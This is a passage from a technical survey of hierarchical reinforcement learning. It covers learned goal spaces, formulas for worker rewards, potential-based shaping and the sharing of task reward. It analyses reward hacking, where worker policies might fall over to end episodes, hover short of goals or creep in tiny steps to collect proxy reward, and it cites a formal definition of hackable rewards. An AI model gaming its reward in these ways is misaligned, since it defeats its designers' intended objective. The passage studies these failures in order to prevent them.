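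### How much a learned goal space can cost

Even if its goals have a clear meaning, a learned goal space may leave out something the agent needs. Nachum and colleagues measure the effect on return by comparing two policies that each make a new choice every c steps. The first can choose any behaviour for those steps, while the second can choose only among the behaviours that the worker produces in response to goals. The *sub-optimality* of the goal space is the largest gap, over all starting states, between the best returns the two can achieve.

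Their main result concerns how well goals can reproduce the effects of behaviours. Suppose that for every state and every behaviour, some goal leads the worker to visit nearly the same states with nearly the same probabilities. Let ε be the largest remaining difference, on a scale from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap, averaged over the c steps with most of the weight on the last. Then:

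sub-optimality ≤ Cε, where C = 2γR / [(1 − γ)(1 − γᶜ)]

R is the largest absolute reward the agent can get in a single step. The goal need not make the worker take the same actions, only actions with the same effect. The condition also fails for a collapsed encoder, because if the worker receives the same input for every goal, different goals cannot produce behaviours with different effects.

With γ = 0.99 and a manager period of ten steps, the constant C is about 2,070R. But the returns of two policies can differ by at most 200R, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.1.

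To turn the bound into a training objective, Nachum and colleagues train a second network alongside the encoder. It receives the current state and the next c actions, and outputs a point p in the goal space where the agent should end up. For each state s′ that the agent then visits, the loss is:

loss = D(φ(s′), p) + log mean exp(−D(φ(s̃), p))

D is a distance, and the mean is over states s̃ drawn at random from past experience. The first term pulls the encodings of states that followed towards the prediction. The second term pushes the encodings of the random states away from it.

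This objective gives no advantage to collapse. If every state has the same encoding, the two terms cancel and the loss is 0. If the encoder instead puts the state that followed at a distance of 0.1 from the prediction and the random states at a distance of 3, the loss is 0.1 − 3 = −2.9, which is much better.

The guarantee doesn't fully apply to the trained system. The bound requires the prediction to be accurate for every state and behaviour, whereas training minimises the average loss over the agent's own experience. The bound also assumes that the worker perfectly optimises its reward, which includes two correction terms that the system can only estimate.

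Nachum and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that had to get through mazes, push blocks and cross a chasm, with ten runs per method. On all but the simplest tasks, where the robot was a single point, it was the only method that performed nearly as well as using the x and y coordinates as goals. Most of the alternatives, which included end-to-end learning, raw observations and autoencoders, made no progress. The learned space also resembled a map of the maze, even when the agent saw only a top-down image.

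Nachum and colleagues suggest that end-to-end learning fails because it leaves the goal space under-defined, so some subtasks have no corresponding goal. Their evidence is that the agents failed at the tasks. They didn't examine the goal spaces that end-to-end learning produced, so the failures are consistent with this explanation but don't confirm it.

### Training the space to change slowly

The objective in *Learning Subgoal Representations with Slow Dynamics* is simpler. The method, LESSON, starts from the idea that a manager who acts only every c steps should set goals in terms of things that change slowly, such as a robot's position, and not the fast movements of its limbs. An encoder trained only to give similar encodings to consecutive states would have an easy way out, which is to map every state to zero. Li and colleagues therefore add a second term:

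loss = d(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) + max(0, m − d(sₜ, sₜ₊c))

Here d is the squared distance between the encodings of two states. The second term penalises the encoder if states c steps apart are closer than a margin m. With m = 1 and c = 10, an all-zero encoder has a loss of 1. An encoder in which the agent moves 0.1 in a straight line at each step has a loss of only 0.01, because states ten steps apart are at the required distance. The all-zero encoder is again a theoretical possibility. Li and colleagues use it to explain their design and do not report observing it.

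The LESSON paper also proves that if the goal space can include only a fixed number of features of the state, choosing the slowest ones makes exploration most efficient. The proof assumes that the features are independent, that the manager sets goals at random and that the worker is already optimal. The paper tests this prediction on a chain of 64 states labelled with binary numbers. Goals based on the lowest digit, which changes fastest, led to the worst exploration, and LESSON's slow features led to the best. In a maze with a four-legged robot, LESSON reached a 100 per cent success rate after 1.5 million steps, more than twice as fast as Nachum and colleagues' method.

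A learned goal space may also be useful for more than one task. Nachum and colleagues reused an encoder from one maze on a reflected maze and a block-pushing task, but trained the policies on the new tasks. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that transferring the representation does not transfer the policy. Li and colleagues transferred both the encoder and the worker, and continued to adjust them while training a new manager from scratch. Their agents learned faster and reached better final results than agents trained without transfer.

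### Keeping old goals meaningful

A goal space can drift during training even if it never collapses. If the encoder changes, the same point may come to refer to a different state, and what the manager has learned about that goal no longer applies. *Active Hierarchical Exploration with Stable Subgoal Representation Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows this drift by plotting the encodings of five paths through a U-shaped maze at several points in training. After 250,000 steps, a manager at the start of the maze should have chosen a goal above its current position in the latent space. After 650,000 steps, it should have chosen one to the right, although neither the maze nor the task had changed.

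Their method, HESS, uses LESSON's loss with a penalty for changing encodings that already work:

penalty = λ(s) ‖φ(s) − φ_old(s)‖

The penalty's weight λ(s) is positive only for the 30 per cent of examples with the lowest loss, so the encoder can keep learning about new parts of the maze without moving the encodings of parts it has already learned. With the penalty, the encodings near the start hardly moved after 250,000 steps. Removing the penalty hurt performance, more so when the agent saw images than when it received direct measurements of the robot's position and velocity. Applying it to too many examples slowed the encoder's learning slightly.

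A stable space doesn't guarantee useful goals. HESS also favours goals in seldom-visited areas, but only if the agent has made progress in that direction. Without this second condition, the manager concentrated on seldom-visited places near the corners of the maze, from which the agent could go no further, and success rates fell sharply. The only reward in these tasks came from reaching a distant target. Li and colleagues note that LESSON, which has no special exploration method for the manager, failed on them even with a good goal space.

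Distances in this kind of space are also reliable only over short ranges. The loss doesn't control the latent distance between states more than c steps apart, so the two ends of the U-shaped maze can be close together in the latent space even though the route between them is long. *Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations* (2025) addresses this with G4RL, which uses a graph to learn how states connect. Plots made at different stages of training suggest that its goal space gradually comes to reflect those connections.

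### Learning the space separately from the policies

Another way to protect the goal space is to build it from a network trained for another purpose, such as prediction. *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) does this in an agent called Director, whose world model uses 1,024 numbers to summarise what the agent has seen and predicts future summaries. The system trains this model alongside its other parts to reconstruct the camera images and predict the task reward. The model can't do this if every state has the same summary, so collapsing would make its loss worse.

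Choosing 1,024 numbers would be too hard for the manager, so an autoencoder compresses each summary into a code made of eight choices with eight possible values each, which gives about 16.8 million codes. A term in the autoencoder's loss encourages it to use all of them. The autoencoder learns from the world model's summaries, but its gradients don't change the world model. Every eight steps, the manager picks a code, and the autoencoder turns it back into a full summary for the worker to match. Because the worker sees this summary rather than the code, changes in the code's meaning have little effect on what the worker has to learn.

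The world model can also turn a goal into an image, so people can see what the manager has set. In one maze, the goals were first a purple wall in the middle, then the object that gave the reward, and then the wall behind it, which led the robot to step onto the object.

Director succeeded in all four mazes that Hafner and colleagues built, using only a first-person camera and readings from the robot's body. A flat agent with the same type of world model succeeded only in the smallest. Director's manager also had an exploration bonus, so the result can't be credited to the goal space alone. It does show that a goal space learned by reconstructing images can work, although Nachum and colleagues got poor results with autoencoders. Unlike a plain autoencoder, Director's world model also has to predict what happens next.

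Several recent methods follow HIQL (2023) in learning from a fixed dataset and building the goal space from a value function. *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) trains a value function V(s, g) on a reward of −1 for every step until the agent reaches the final goal, so the value reflects how far away the goal is. It first passes the goal through an encoder, which it trains together with the value function. If the encoder mapped all goals to one point, the value function could not distinguish near goals from distant ones, and its estimates would be less accurate.

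The manager then learns to predict the encodings of states that came c steps later in the data, giving more weight to those that brought the agent closer to the final goal. This keeps its subgoals close to states that some earlier agent reached.

*Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) describes HIQL as learning its encoder only from the value estimates and then freezing it, so training the policies can't change how goals are encoded. But accurate values don't guarantee that the encoder keeps everything the worker needs. Suppose one goal is five steps to the agent's left and another is five steps to its right. Both have the same value. HIQL's encoder takes both the current state and the goal as input, so it could give the two goals the same code without causing any error in the value estimates, and the worker would be unable to tell which way to go.

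Letting the policies influence the encoder could help with this, so strict separation may not always be best. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets gradients from both policies reach the encoder on maze tasks and reports a slight improvement. The encoder is less likely to collapse to a constant here than with a distance-based subgoal reward, because the worker learns by reproducing good actions from the dataset. A constant encoding would make the manager's prediction trivial, but the worker could no longer tell which actions suited which goal.

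## Writing the worker's reward

The goal space determines which goals the manager can set, but the designer still has to decide how much reward the worker gets on the way to each one. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Timed Subgoals* (Gürtler, Büchler and Martius, 2021) distinguishes three common rules: penalise the worker at every step until it reaches the goal, reward it for being close, or reward it for moving in the right direction. All three can reward behaviour that doesn't help with the task. Some of these failures have appeared in experiments, while others follow from the formulas and designers try to prevent them in advance.

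### The three formulas

A *success-only* reward depends only on whether the worker has reached its goal. Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), a system by Levy and colleagues, uses this version:

r = 0 if the new state is within a set distance of g, and −1 otherwise

The worker receives a reward of −1 for every step that falls short of the goal, so it maximizes its total reward by reaching the goal as soon as possible. The manager sets a new goal when the worker reaches the current one or has taken a fixed number of actions. *MGHRL* (2019) applies the same rule to simulated robots, where the worker's reward depends only on the position of the gripper and not on the outcome of the task.

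With this rule, a near miss is penalised as much as a move in the wrong direction, so an untrained worker learns little from its failures. HAC compensates by relabelling failed attempts, also storing a copy of the experience with the goal changed to the state the worker reached.

A *distance* reward does distinguish a near miss from a wrong move:

r = −‖s + g − s′‖

In HIRO, the system presented in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the goal g is a desired change in the state s, so the target is s + g. After every step, the worker's reward is the negative of its remaining distance from the target. The system then subtracts the movement from g, which keeps the target in the same place. This reward gives the worker useful feedback from the start, before it can reach any goals. According to *S3* (2026), most methods that shape the worker's reward use the negative distance.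 *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) describes a variant that squares the distance and measures it in a learned goal space.

A *directional* reward compares the worker's movement with the direction the manager chose. In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, it is an average over the last c steps:

r = (1/c) Σ cos(sₜ − sₜ₋ᵢ, gₜ₋ᵢ), for i from 1 to c

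For each i, the formula compares the latent state's movement over the last i steps with the goal from i steps ago. The reward is 1 if every movement points exactly in its goal's direction.

### When ending the episode saves reward

Suppose a walking robot starts 5 units from its goal and can cover 0.5 units per step for 10 steps. With the distance reward and no discounting, a worker that walks to the goal loses 4.5 after the first step, then 4, and so on down to 0, for a total reward of −22.5. If the robot instead falls over at once, and falling ends the episode, the worker loses only 5. It also avoids any losses on later subgoals. Falling is therefore the better policy for the worker, although it ends any chance of completing the task.

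Squaring the distance doesn't help, because falling still returns more (−25) than walking (−71.25). HAC's rule has the same flaw if the penalties stop after a fall, since walking then returns −9 and falling −1. In all these cases, every step short of the goal has a negative reward, so a shorter episode accumulates fewer penalties.

One remedy is to add a constant to the reward at every step. With a constant of 10, walking returns 77.5 and falling returns 5. The designer could also add a penalty for falling, but it would have to exceed 17.5 here, and 85 for a goal 10 units away with 20 steps to reach it.

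Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues (2019), in *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, use an offset for a simulated two-legged robot dribbling a football to a target. They set it to the largest possible distance in the goal space so that the worker's reward is always positive. The offset is about 12.3 per step, calculated from the limits they give for the space's 14 dimensions.

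Kreidieh and colleagues added the offset as a precaution. They say that episodes often ended early because the robot fell, and that with positive rewards, the worker loses future reward when this happens. They don't report a worker that learned to fall on purpose, and an untrained two-legged robot often falls anyway. In another of their tasks, a four-legged robot collects apples and avoids bombs, and the episode also ends if it falls. They used the distance reward there without an offset, and the hierarchical agents still learned to collect apples, so the flaw in the formula doesn't always ruin training.

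If the worker's rewards stop when it reaches the goal, an offset can let it earn more by hovering nearby than by arriving. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), for example, defines the worker's objective as its total discounted reward until the option ends. Suppose the robot has 20 steps and reaching the goal ends the subtask. Walking straight there still returns 77.5. If the robot instead stops 0.5 units short and stays there, the worker collects 9.5 at every remaining step, which brings its total to 172.

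The worker has no incentive to hover short of its goal in Kreidieh and colleagues' system, because the manager sets goals at fixed intervals and the worker goes on collecting reward after it arrives. Gürtler and colleagues note that distance and directional rewards usually go with a fixed manager period, while success-only rewards suit a manager that waits for the worker to arrive. A designer who adds an offset to the reward when the manager waits for arrival creates the incentive to hover. By contrast, in language-model training, *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) scores individual tool calls with −1 or 0, so an agent cannot build up reward by repeating pointless commands.

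### Small steps in the right direction

The directional reward does not depend on how far the worker moves. If the goal is (1, 0), a move of (0.01, 0) has a cosine similarity of 1, while a move of (1, 1) scores only 0.71, even though it takes the agent 100 times as far in the goal direction. If the manager's plan requires the agent to cross a room within ten steps, a worker that makes tiny moves in the right direction can earn the full reward and leave the agent almost where it started.

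Multiplying the cosine by the length of the move would give 0.01 for the small step and 1 for the large one. But the worker would then get more reward the further it went, even if the manager's subgoal was only a short move.

Vezhnevets and colleagues got better Atari scores with directional goals than with absolute ones, but this doesn't show that the directional reward is safer. They changed the worker's reward along with the type of goal, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. They also didn't measure how far the worker moved in response to each goal, and their worker received the task reward too, which gave it a reason not to creep.

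### Workers that arrive too early

The clearest measured conflict between subgoal reward and task performance comes from Gürtler and colleagues' tests of HAC on three tasks with moving objects. HAC's success-only reward trains the worker to reach each goal as quickly as possible. This helps in a maze where nothing else moves but can cause failure when timing matters.

In one task, a simulated robot arm has to return a tennis ball to a target area. The manager's goals specify the state of the arm but not of the ball. HAC initially learned to return a small fraction of the balls, but its performance fell after about 1.5 million steps. Gürtler and colleagues suggest that as the worker got better at reaching its goals, it became too fast for a short sequence of them to produce a well-timed stroke.

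In another task, a sailing ship has to pass a drawbridge just after it opens. The ship cannot brake, so the agent has to wait before unfurling the sails. HAC earned a lower return than a flat agent, which unfurled them at once. Once HAC's worker had learned to reach its goals quickly, the manager had too few subgoals to make it wait long enough. More subgoals would have helped, but each would have covered less time, which reduces the benefit of having a manager.

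The third task requires the agent to set a platform moving at the right moment and use it later to reach a goal. HAC's average success rate levelled off at about 40 per cent. Some runs learned the task but usually lost the solution quickly as the worker kept improving.

Gürtler and colleagues fixed this by having the manager say when to reach each goal as well as where:

r = 1 if the worker is within the set distance of g at the chosen time, and 0 otherwise

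The worker now gains nothing by arriving early. The manager also takes back control at the chosen time, whether or not the worker has succeeded. With this method, the success rate on the platform task rose to about 86 per cent. On the tennis task it reached about 40 per cent within 20 million steps. Results on both tasks varied widely between runs.

Simply adding a time to HAC's goals worsened its results on the platform task. If the worker missed the chosen time, it spent its remaining actions pursuing a goal it could no longer reach. The fix therefore depended on when control returned to the manager as well as on the reward. Timed goals also make the worker's behaviour more predictable for the manager while both are learning, so the improvement cannot be credited to the reward alone.

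The timed rule still checks the worker's state at only one moment. If a goal specifies only a position, a gripper that passes through it at full speed earns the same reward as one that stops there, and the worker may leave the robot in a poor state for the next subgoal. Designers can prevent this by adding a speed limit to the test. In a pendulum swing-up task, for instance, the agent succeeds only if the pendulum's position is inside a box around the goal and its speed is below a set limit. Dwiel, Candadai and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Policy Learning is Sensitive to Goal Space Design*, mention this test to show how arbitrary definitions of success can be, since someone has to choose the size of the box. They don't present it as a fix for workers that raced through their goals.

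### Goals that include irrelevant details

A distance reward covers every dimension of the goal, including those that matter little to the task. Suppose a goal asks a robot to move 3 units forward and change its joint angles by a total distance of 4. The overall distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The remaining distance is 4 if the worker only moves forward and 3 if it only adjusts the joints, so it earns more for adjusting the joints, even if the task depends only on the robot's position.

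The designer can reduce this problem by limiting the range of goals the manager can set in each dimension. HIRO's goals for a four-legged robot include its orientation and joint angles, but Kreidieh and colleagues report limits of ±10 for its horizontal position and no more than ±1 for anything else. Together, the other dimensions contribute at most about 2.4 to the initial distance from the goal. A worker with a goal 10 units away therefore has to walk to earn much reward. But when the goal is only 1 unit away, the robot's pose can still affect the reward more than its position.

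No choice of limits can help if the goal space leaves out location altogether. HIRO did poorly with camera images in Nachum and colleagues' tests, and again in *Sub-policy Adaptation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019), where the robot had only readings similar to those of a laser scanner. A smaller distance between two sets of such readings need not mean that the robot is closer to where the task requires it to be. The result shows that the reward gave poor guidance, but it does not establish that the worker had found a way to exploit it.

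Dwiel and colleagues tested how a single irrelevant goal dimension affects HAC on a simulated robot arm that had to move its gripper to a target. They added a number that was always zero to the three coordinates of each goal, to imitate an unused dimension in a learned goal space. HAC converged after 10 epochs without the extra number but failed to converge in 100 epochs with it. Rotating the coordinates had no effect.

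The reason seems to lie with the manager. A flat agent using the worker's learning method did just as well with the extra number as without it, so Dwiel and colleagues concluded that the manager had trouble choosing goals the worker could reach. Their settings show how this could happen. The manager could choose any value from −0.1 to 0.1 in each dimension, and the worker had to come within 0.1 of the goal overall. If the goal's value in the dimension that never changed was 0.08, the gripper had to come within 0.06 of the requested position, and if it was 0.1, no position was close enough.

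Dwiel and colleagues then removed the extra number from the manager's own goal but left it in the goals that the manager set. None of 10 trials converged. They also tried penalising the manager for goals that the worker failed to reach, and replacing the manager's goals in stored experience with the states that the worker had reached, but neither change was enough. Leaving out the irrelevant number works, but the designer has to know that it is irrelevant.

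### Rewards for meeting any of several subgoals

A designer can also give the worker several subgoals at once. *Learning and Exploiting Multiple Subgoals for Fast Exploration in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Xing, 2019) uses three in Atari games: change the pixels in one of 36 blocks of the screen, change a particular feature computed by a neural network, and move in a given direction. The worker receives the sum of the rewards for the subgoals it satisfies, so it can ignore a difficult subgoal and collect the rewards for easier ones.

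The individual formulas leave room for this too. The reward for pixels is:

r = η × (squared change inside the chosen block) / (squared change across the whole screen)

If nothing changes outside the block, the worker gets the full reward η for even the smallest change inside it. The direction reward is 0.01 whenever the chosen action matches the manager's direction. This reward depends on the action and not its result, so an agent that keeps walking into a wall can collect it indefinitely.

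Xing didn't measure how often workers did such things. In the closest test, Xing added a randomly chosen subgoal and rewarded the worker for satisfying it, as with any other subgoal. Performance fell, but Xing still considered it satisfactory. This suggests that some useless reward doesn't necessarily ruin the system, although the worker also received the task reward. In the game Alien, the agent with all three subgoals scored about twice as much as the agent with one, but in Frostbite they scored about the same.

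### A formal definition of reward hacking

*Reward hacking* is the general term for cases in which optimising an imperfect reward leads to poor results by the intended one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define when this is possible. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the imperfect reward, called the proxy, and let J₂(π) be its expected return under the true reward. For a given environment and set of policies, the two rewards are *hackable* if the set contains policies π and π′ for which:

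J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, changing the policy can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. In a hierarchy, the proxy is the subgoal reward, the true reward is the task reward, and π and π′ are two possible workers under the same manager. On the tennis task, a slower and a faster worker would be such a pair if the same sequence of goals produced a well-timed stroke only with the slower worker.

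Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 under the true reward. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, even though that is worth less, so the pair of rewards is hackable. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, the pair is not hackable, as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does.

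This changes if a robot can choose at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic and scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten, so it averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. Switching from the second robot to the first raises the proxy return but nearly halves the true one.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is almost unavoidable when the set contains all policies, including stochastic ones. Two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. Restricting the set to policies that do well on the proxy doesn't remove the problem, but other unhackable pairs do exist for any finite set of policies.

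By this standard, nearly every useful subgoal reward is hackable, so the label alone gives little information about a particular system. A reward counts as hackable if a harmful change of policy exists, even if training never makes that change. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative. They also describe experiments by Pan and colleagues, who wrote imperfect rewards for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

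### Potential-based shaping

*Shaping* means giving an agent extra rewards to help it learn. These rewards can be added without changing how the original reward ranks policies, but careless shaping can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for progress as it learned to ride a bicycle towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

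Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to prevent this. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the potential is the negative of the distance to the goal and γ is 1. The agent gains 1 for every unit it moves closer and loses 1 for every unit it moves away. If it moves in a loop, it ends at the same distance from the goal, so it gains nothing overall.

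The same cancellation happens on any route. The potential of each state along the way counts once positively when the agent arrives and once negatively when it leaves. With discounting, the total over T steps is:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero whenever an episode ends, the total bonus is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy gets the same bonus from a given starting state, so the ranking of policies stays the same. This holds for any choice of Φ, although a poor choice may not speed up learning.

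Suppose the walking robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and we add the shaping reward with γ = 1. The robot starts at a potential of −5. If it walks to the goal, it collects 0.5 at each of ten steps and then 1 for arriving, for a total of 6. If it falls, the episode ends at a potential of zero, so it collects 5 from shaping and nothing else. The robot no longer gains by falling, because its total is then lower by exactly the reward for reaching the goal. HIRO's distance reward instead penalizes the distance itself at every step, so the total depends on how long the worker spends at each distance.

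Ng and colleagues also proved that the condition is necessary. An extra reward for transitions that doesn't meet it may lead to a worse policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced some known failures of shaping to rewards that didn't meet the condition, and gave methods for building potentials from distances and subgoals.

In a hierarchy, the potential has to depend on the manager's current goal as well as the state. When the manager sets a new goal, the distance to the goal changes suddenly, and the shaping reward has to include that change. Otherwise the shaping terms no longer cancel, and the worker can gain or lose reward every time the goal changes.

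The guarantee also covers only the reward to which the designer adds the shaping. If that reward is a success-only subgoal reward, the best worker still does whatever maximises it, including rushing towards a drawbridge that hasn't opened. If it is the task reward, the best worker is the one that does best on the task, and the manager's goals are only hints, which the worker can ignore when they don't help.

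## Deciding whether the worker also receives the task reward

A designer who adds subgoal shaping to the task reward gives up reward hiding, the rule that a worker earns reward only for obeying its manager. Early designs already differed on this rule. Dayan and Hinton describe two pole-balancing systems that Jameson developed independently in 1992. In one, the lower level's reward depended only on how closely it followed the upper level's commands. In the other, both levels received the task reward, and the lower level's predictions of future reward also had to depend on the upper level's output. Both systems learned to balance the pole for long periods.

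### Reasons to hide it

With reward hiding, the worker can learn useful skills before the agent has ever solved the task. A policy that learns only from the task reward lacks this head start. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Advantage-Based Auxiliary Rewards*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2019) trained a flat agent on two mazes in which only the goal gave a positive reward, and its success rate stayed close to zero. In another task, a four-legged robot had to collect food and avoid bombs, with a penalty of 10 for falling over. The flat agent's return rose, but only because the robot learned to stand still.

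Distant task rewards also give unclear guidance on individual actions. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a target 300 steps away, and γ is 0.99. A step towards the target leads to a state worth about 0.0495, and a step away leads to one worth about 0.0486. An estimation error of 0.001 could hide the difference. For a subgoal ten steps away, the two values are 0.914 and 0.895, so the difference is about 18 times as large.

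*Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (2025) tested how much this matters, using a fixed dataset of a four-legged robot walking through a large maze. A flat policy that learned from estimates for the distant goal succeeded in 16 per cent of attempts. When training instead judged each action by progress towards a nearby subgoal, the success rate rose to 55 per cent. HIQL, which has separate policies for the two levels, reached 90 per cent, so the clearer signal explains only part of its advantage.

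The worker may also be unable to see what the task reward depends on. In Li and colleagues' mazes, it received the robot's joint angles but no information about the walls or the goal. If such a worker received the raw task reward, the same movement would earn a large reward in one place and none in another, and the worker could not tell why from the joint angles.

Finally, a worker that has learned only to reach subgoals can be reused for other tasks. *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still follows the strict rule, giving the worker a distance reward and the manager the task reward. It lists reusable low-level behaviours among the benefits of setting goals for the worker.

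### Reasons to share it

Early in training, the manager has learned little about the task and often sets mistaken subgoals. It might send a foraging robot to an empty corner when there is food one step off the route. A worker rewarded only for reaching the subgoal has no incentive to collect that food.

Even a good manager may be unable to specify everything that matters. In Director, for example, the manager sets a goal only every eight steps. Hafner and colleagues suggest that a worker that also receives the task reward can fill in details that the manager's goals are too coarse to specify.

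### A weighted sum of both rewards

*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* takes a middle course. The worker maximises:

R + αR_sub

The worker maximizes R + αR_sub, where R is the task return, R_sub is the return from the subgoal reward, and α sets how much the subgoals count. With α = 0, the worker learns from the task reward alone. Increasing α rewards the worker more for following subgoals without reducing the weight on the task return.

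The manager and worker can also discount future rewards at different rates. In most of the Atari experiments, the worker's γ was 0.95 and the manager's was 0.95 or 0.99. A task reward 60 steps away keeps less than 5 per cent of its value at 0.95 and 55 per cent at 0.99. The worker therefore responds mainly to task rewards that arrive soon.

Vezhnevets and colleagues also trained a version whose worker received only the subgoal reward. This version did better than the three variants that changed how the manager learned or what its goals meant, but worse than the full system, so they concluded that the worker benefits from the task reward. Their learning curves average the best five of 100 runs with randomly chosen settings, so they show what each version can achieve with a lot of tuning rather than its typical performance.

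In a separate test, they varied α between 0 and 1 and kept the other settings fixed. Scores clearly rose with α on Gravitar and Amidar, but on other games the best value could be below 1. This may be partly because the same α can make subgoals dominate in one game and matter little in another. Both rewards lie between −1 and 1 at each step, but a worker can earn subgoal reward at every step, while some games rarely give task rewards.

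Hafner and colleagues object that when the worker receives the task reward, it is unclear whether the manager helps, since the worker might have learned the task anyway. They also say that FeUdal Networks showed no clear benefit over a flat agent. This second claim seems too harsh, because FeUdal Networks scored about seven times as much as the other agents on Frostbite and learned much faster on Montezuma's Revenge, although the flat agent did better on Seaquest, Breakout and Alien. But we can't tell from these scores how much of the gain came from the worker following the manager's goals.

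*Feudal Graph Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also adds the task reward at every level. It keeps subgoal rewards between 0 and 2, so that lower levels don't lose reward early in training for failing to follow goals in a latent space.

### When the worker will disobey

Suppose that obeying the manager gives the worker a subgoal return of 8 and a task return of 0, while a shortcut gives a subgoal return of 2 and a task return of 5. The worker obeys if:

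8α > 5 + 2α, or α > 5/6

With α = 0.5, the worker gets a return of 6 from the shortcut and 4 from obeying. With α = 1, it gets 7 from the shortcut and 8 from obeying. In general, obeying gives the worker a higher return only if α exceeds the task return it gives up divided by the subgoal return it gains.

If the manager's subgoal leads nowhere, the shortcut is the better choice, and the designer would want α to be below 5/6. Suppose instead that the subgoal is to fetch a key, which leads to a task reward of 20 after 120 steps, and that taking the shortcut loses this reward. With the manager's γ of 0.99, the later reward is worth 6.0 now, more than the shortcut's 5, so fetching the key is better. With the worker's γ of 0.95, it is worth only 0.04, and the α above which the worker obeys hardly changes, from 0.833 to 0.826. Almost no value of α makes the worker disobey in the first case and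 obey in the second.

Disobedience also affects what the manager learns. If the manager uses ordinary Q-learning and the worker takes the shortcut, the manager credits its goal with a return of 5, although carrying out the goal would have given 0. The estimate remains accurate only while the worker keeps disobeying. If the worker takes the shortcut whichever goal the manager sets, every goal gets the same value and the manager has no basis for choosing between them.

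Dayan and Hinton's system avoids this by discarding the experience. In FeUdal Networks, the manager instead learns to set the shortcut as a goal if it gives a better return than expected. But the justification for the manager's update rule assumes that the worker usually follows the manager's goals, which is less likely when α is low.

### Rewarding progress as the manager estimates it

Li and colleagues' system, HAAR, does without a subgoal reward and an α. Its manager picks one of six skills, and the worker carries it out for k steps. The worker's reward at each of those steps is:

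r = [R_k + γV(s′) − V(s)] / k

R_k is the task reward collected over the k steps, V is the manager's value function, and s and s′ are the states before and after. The part in brackets estimates the advantage of the manager's choice. With k = 10 and γ = 0.99, if the agent collects no task reward but moves from a state with value 2 to one with value 3, the advantage is 0.97 and the worker gets 0.097 per step. If it ends in a state with value 1 instead, the worker gets −0.101 per step. The worker gets the same reward for every step, including any that moved the agent the wrong way.

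The part in brackets has the same form as the task reward plus potential-based shaping, with the manager's value function as the potential. The value function can supply information that a designer would otherwise have to provide. In the earlier two-door example, an accurate one would give the correct exit values of −12 and −4.

Li and colleagues argue that training the worker to earn more of this reward also increases the task return. If the worker stays fixed, the manager's objective is the task return. If the manager stays fixed, the change in task return from a new worker equals the expected discounted sum of the manager's advantages under that worker, computed with the old value function. The worker's objective is approximately this sum multiplied by a positive constant, so increasing one increases the other.

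The argument has three conditions:

- The training algorithm must reliably improve each level on its own objective.
- One level must stay fixed while the other changes.
- Both discount factors must be close to 1, and k must not be too large.

The experiments depart from all three to some extent. The training algorithm, TRPO, guarantees improvement only approximately. Li and colleagues also update both levels from the same batch of experience. In one maze, updating them together was about twice as fast as alternating between them and led to the same final success rate.

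The third condition is harder to meet than it looks, because the worker discounts at every step and the manager only once every k steps. Both used a factor of 0.99, and in the four-legged robot's maze k started at 100. Over one skill, the worker's discount was therefore 0.37 and the manager's was 0.99, so the approximation was poor early in training. By the end, k had fallen to 10 and the worker's discount over one skill had risen to 0.90. The argument also depends on accurate advantage estimates. If the manager overestimates a state's value, the worker earns reward for going there.

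HAAR also loses the main benefit of reward hiding. Until the agent has found some task reward, the manager's value function and the worker's reward both contain little information. Li and colleagues therefore pre-train the skills, and they report that the choice of pre-training strongly affects performance.

Given those skills, HAAR learned faster and reached better results on all three tasks than a system that kept the same skills fixed. In a maze for a simulated swimming robot, it reached a success rate of almost 100 per cent in fewer than 200 rounds of training. This shows that adapting the skills to the task helps, but none of the four baselines gave its worker a weighted sum of task and subgoal reward, so the experiments do not compare HAAR with that approach.

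Transferring only the trained worker to a mirrored or spiral maze made learning much faster than starting from scratch, and transferring the manager as well helped further. A worker can therefore learn from the task reward and still be useful elsewhere, at least if it doesn't see details specific to one maze.

*HiPER* (2026) uses a related idea for agents built on language models. Both levels learn from the task return, and the credit for the last action under each subgoal depends on the high-level value of the state where the next subgoal begins. This encourages the lower level to end each subgoal in a state that is good for the rest of the task.

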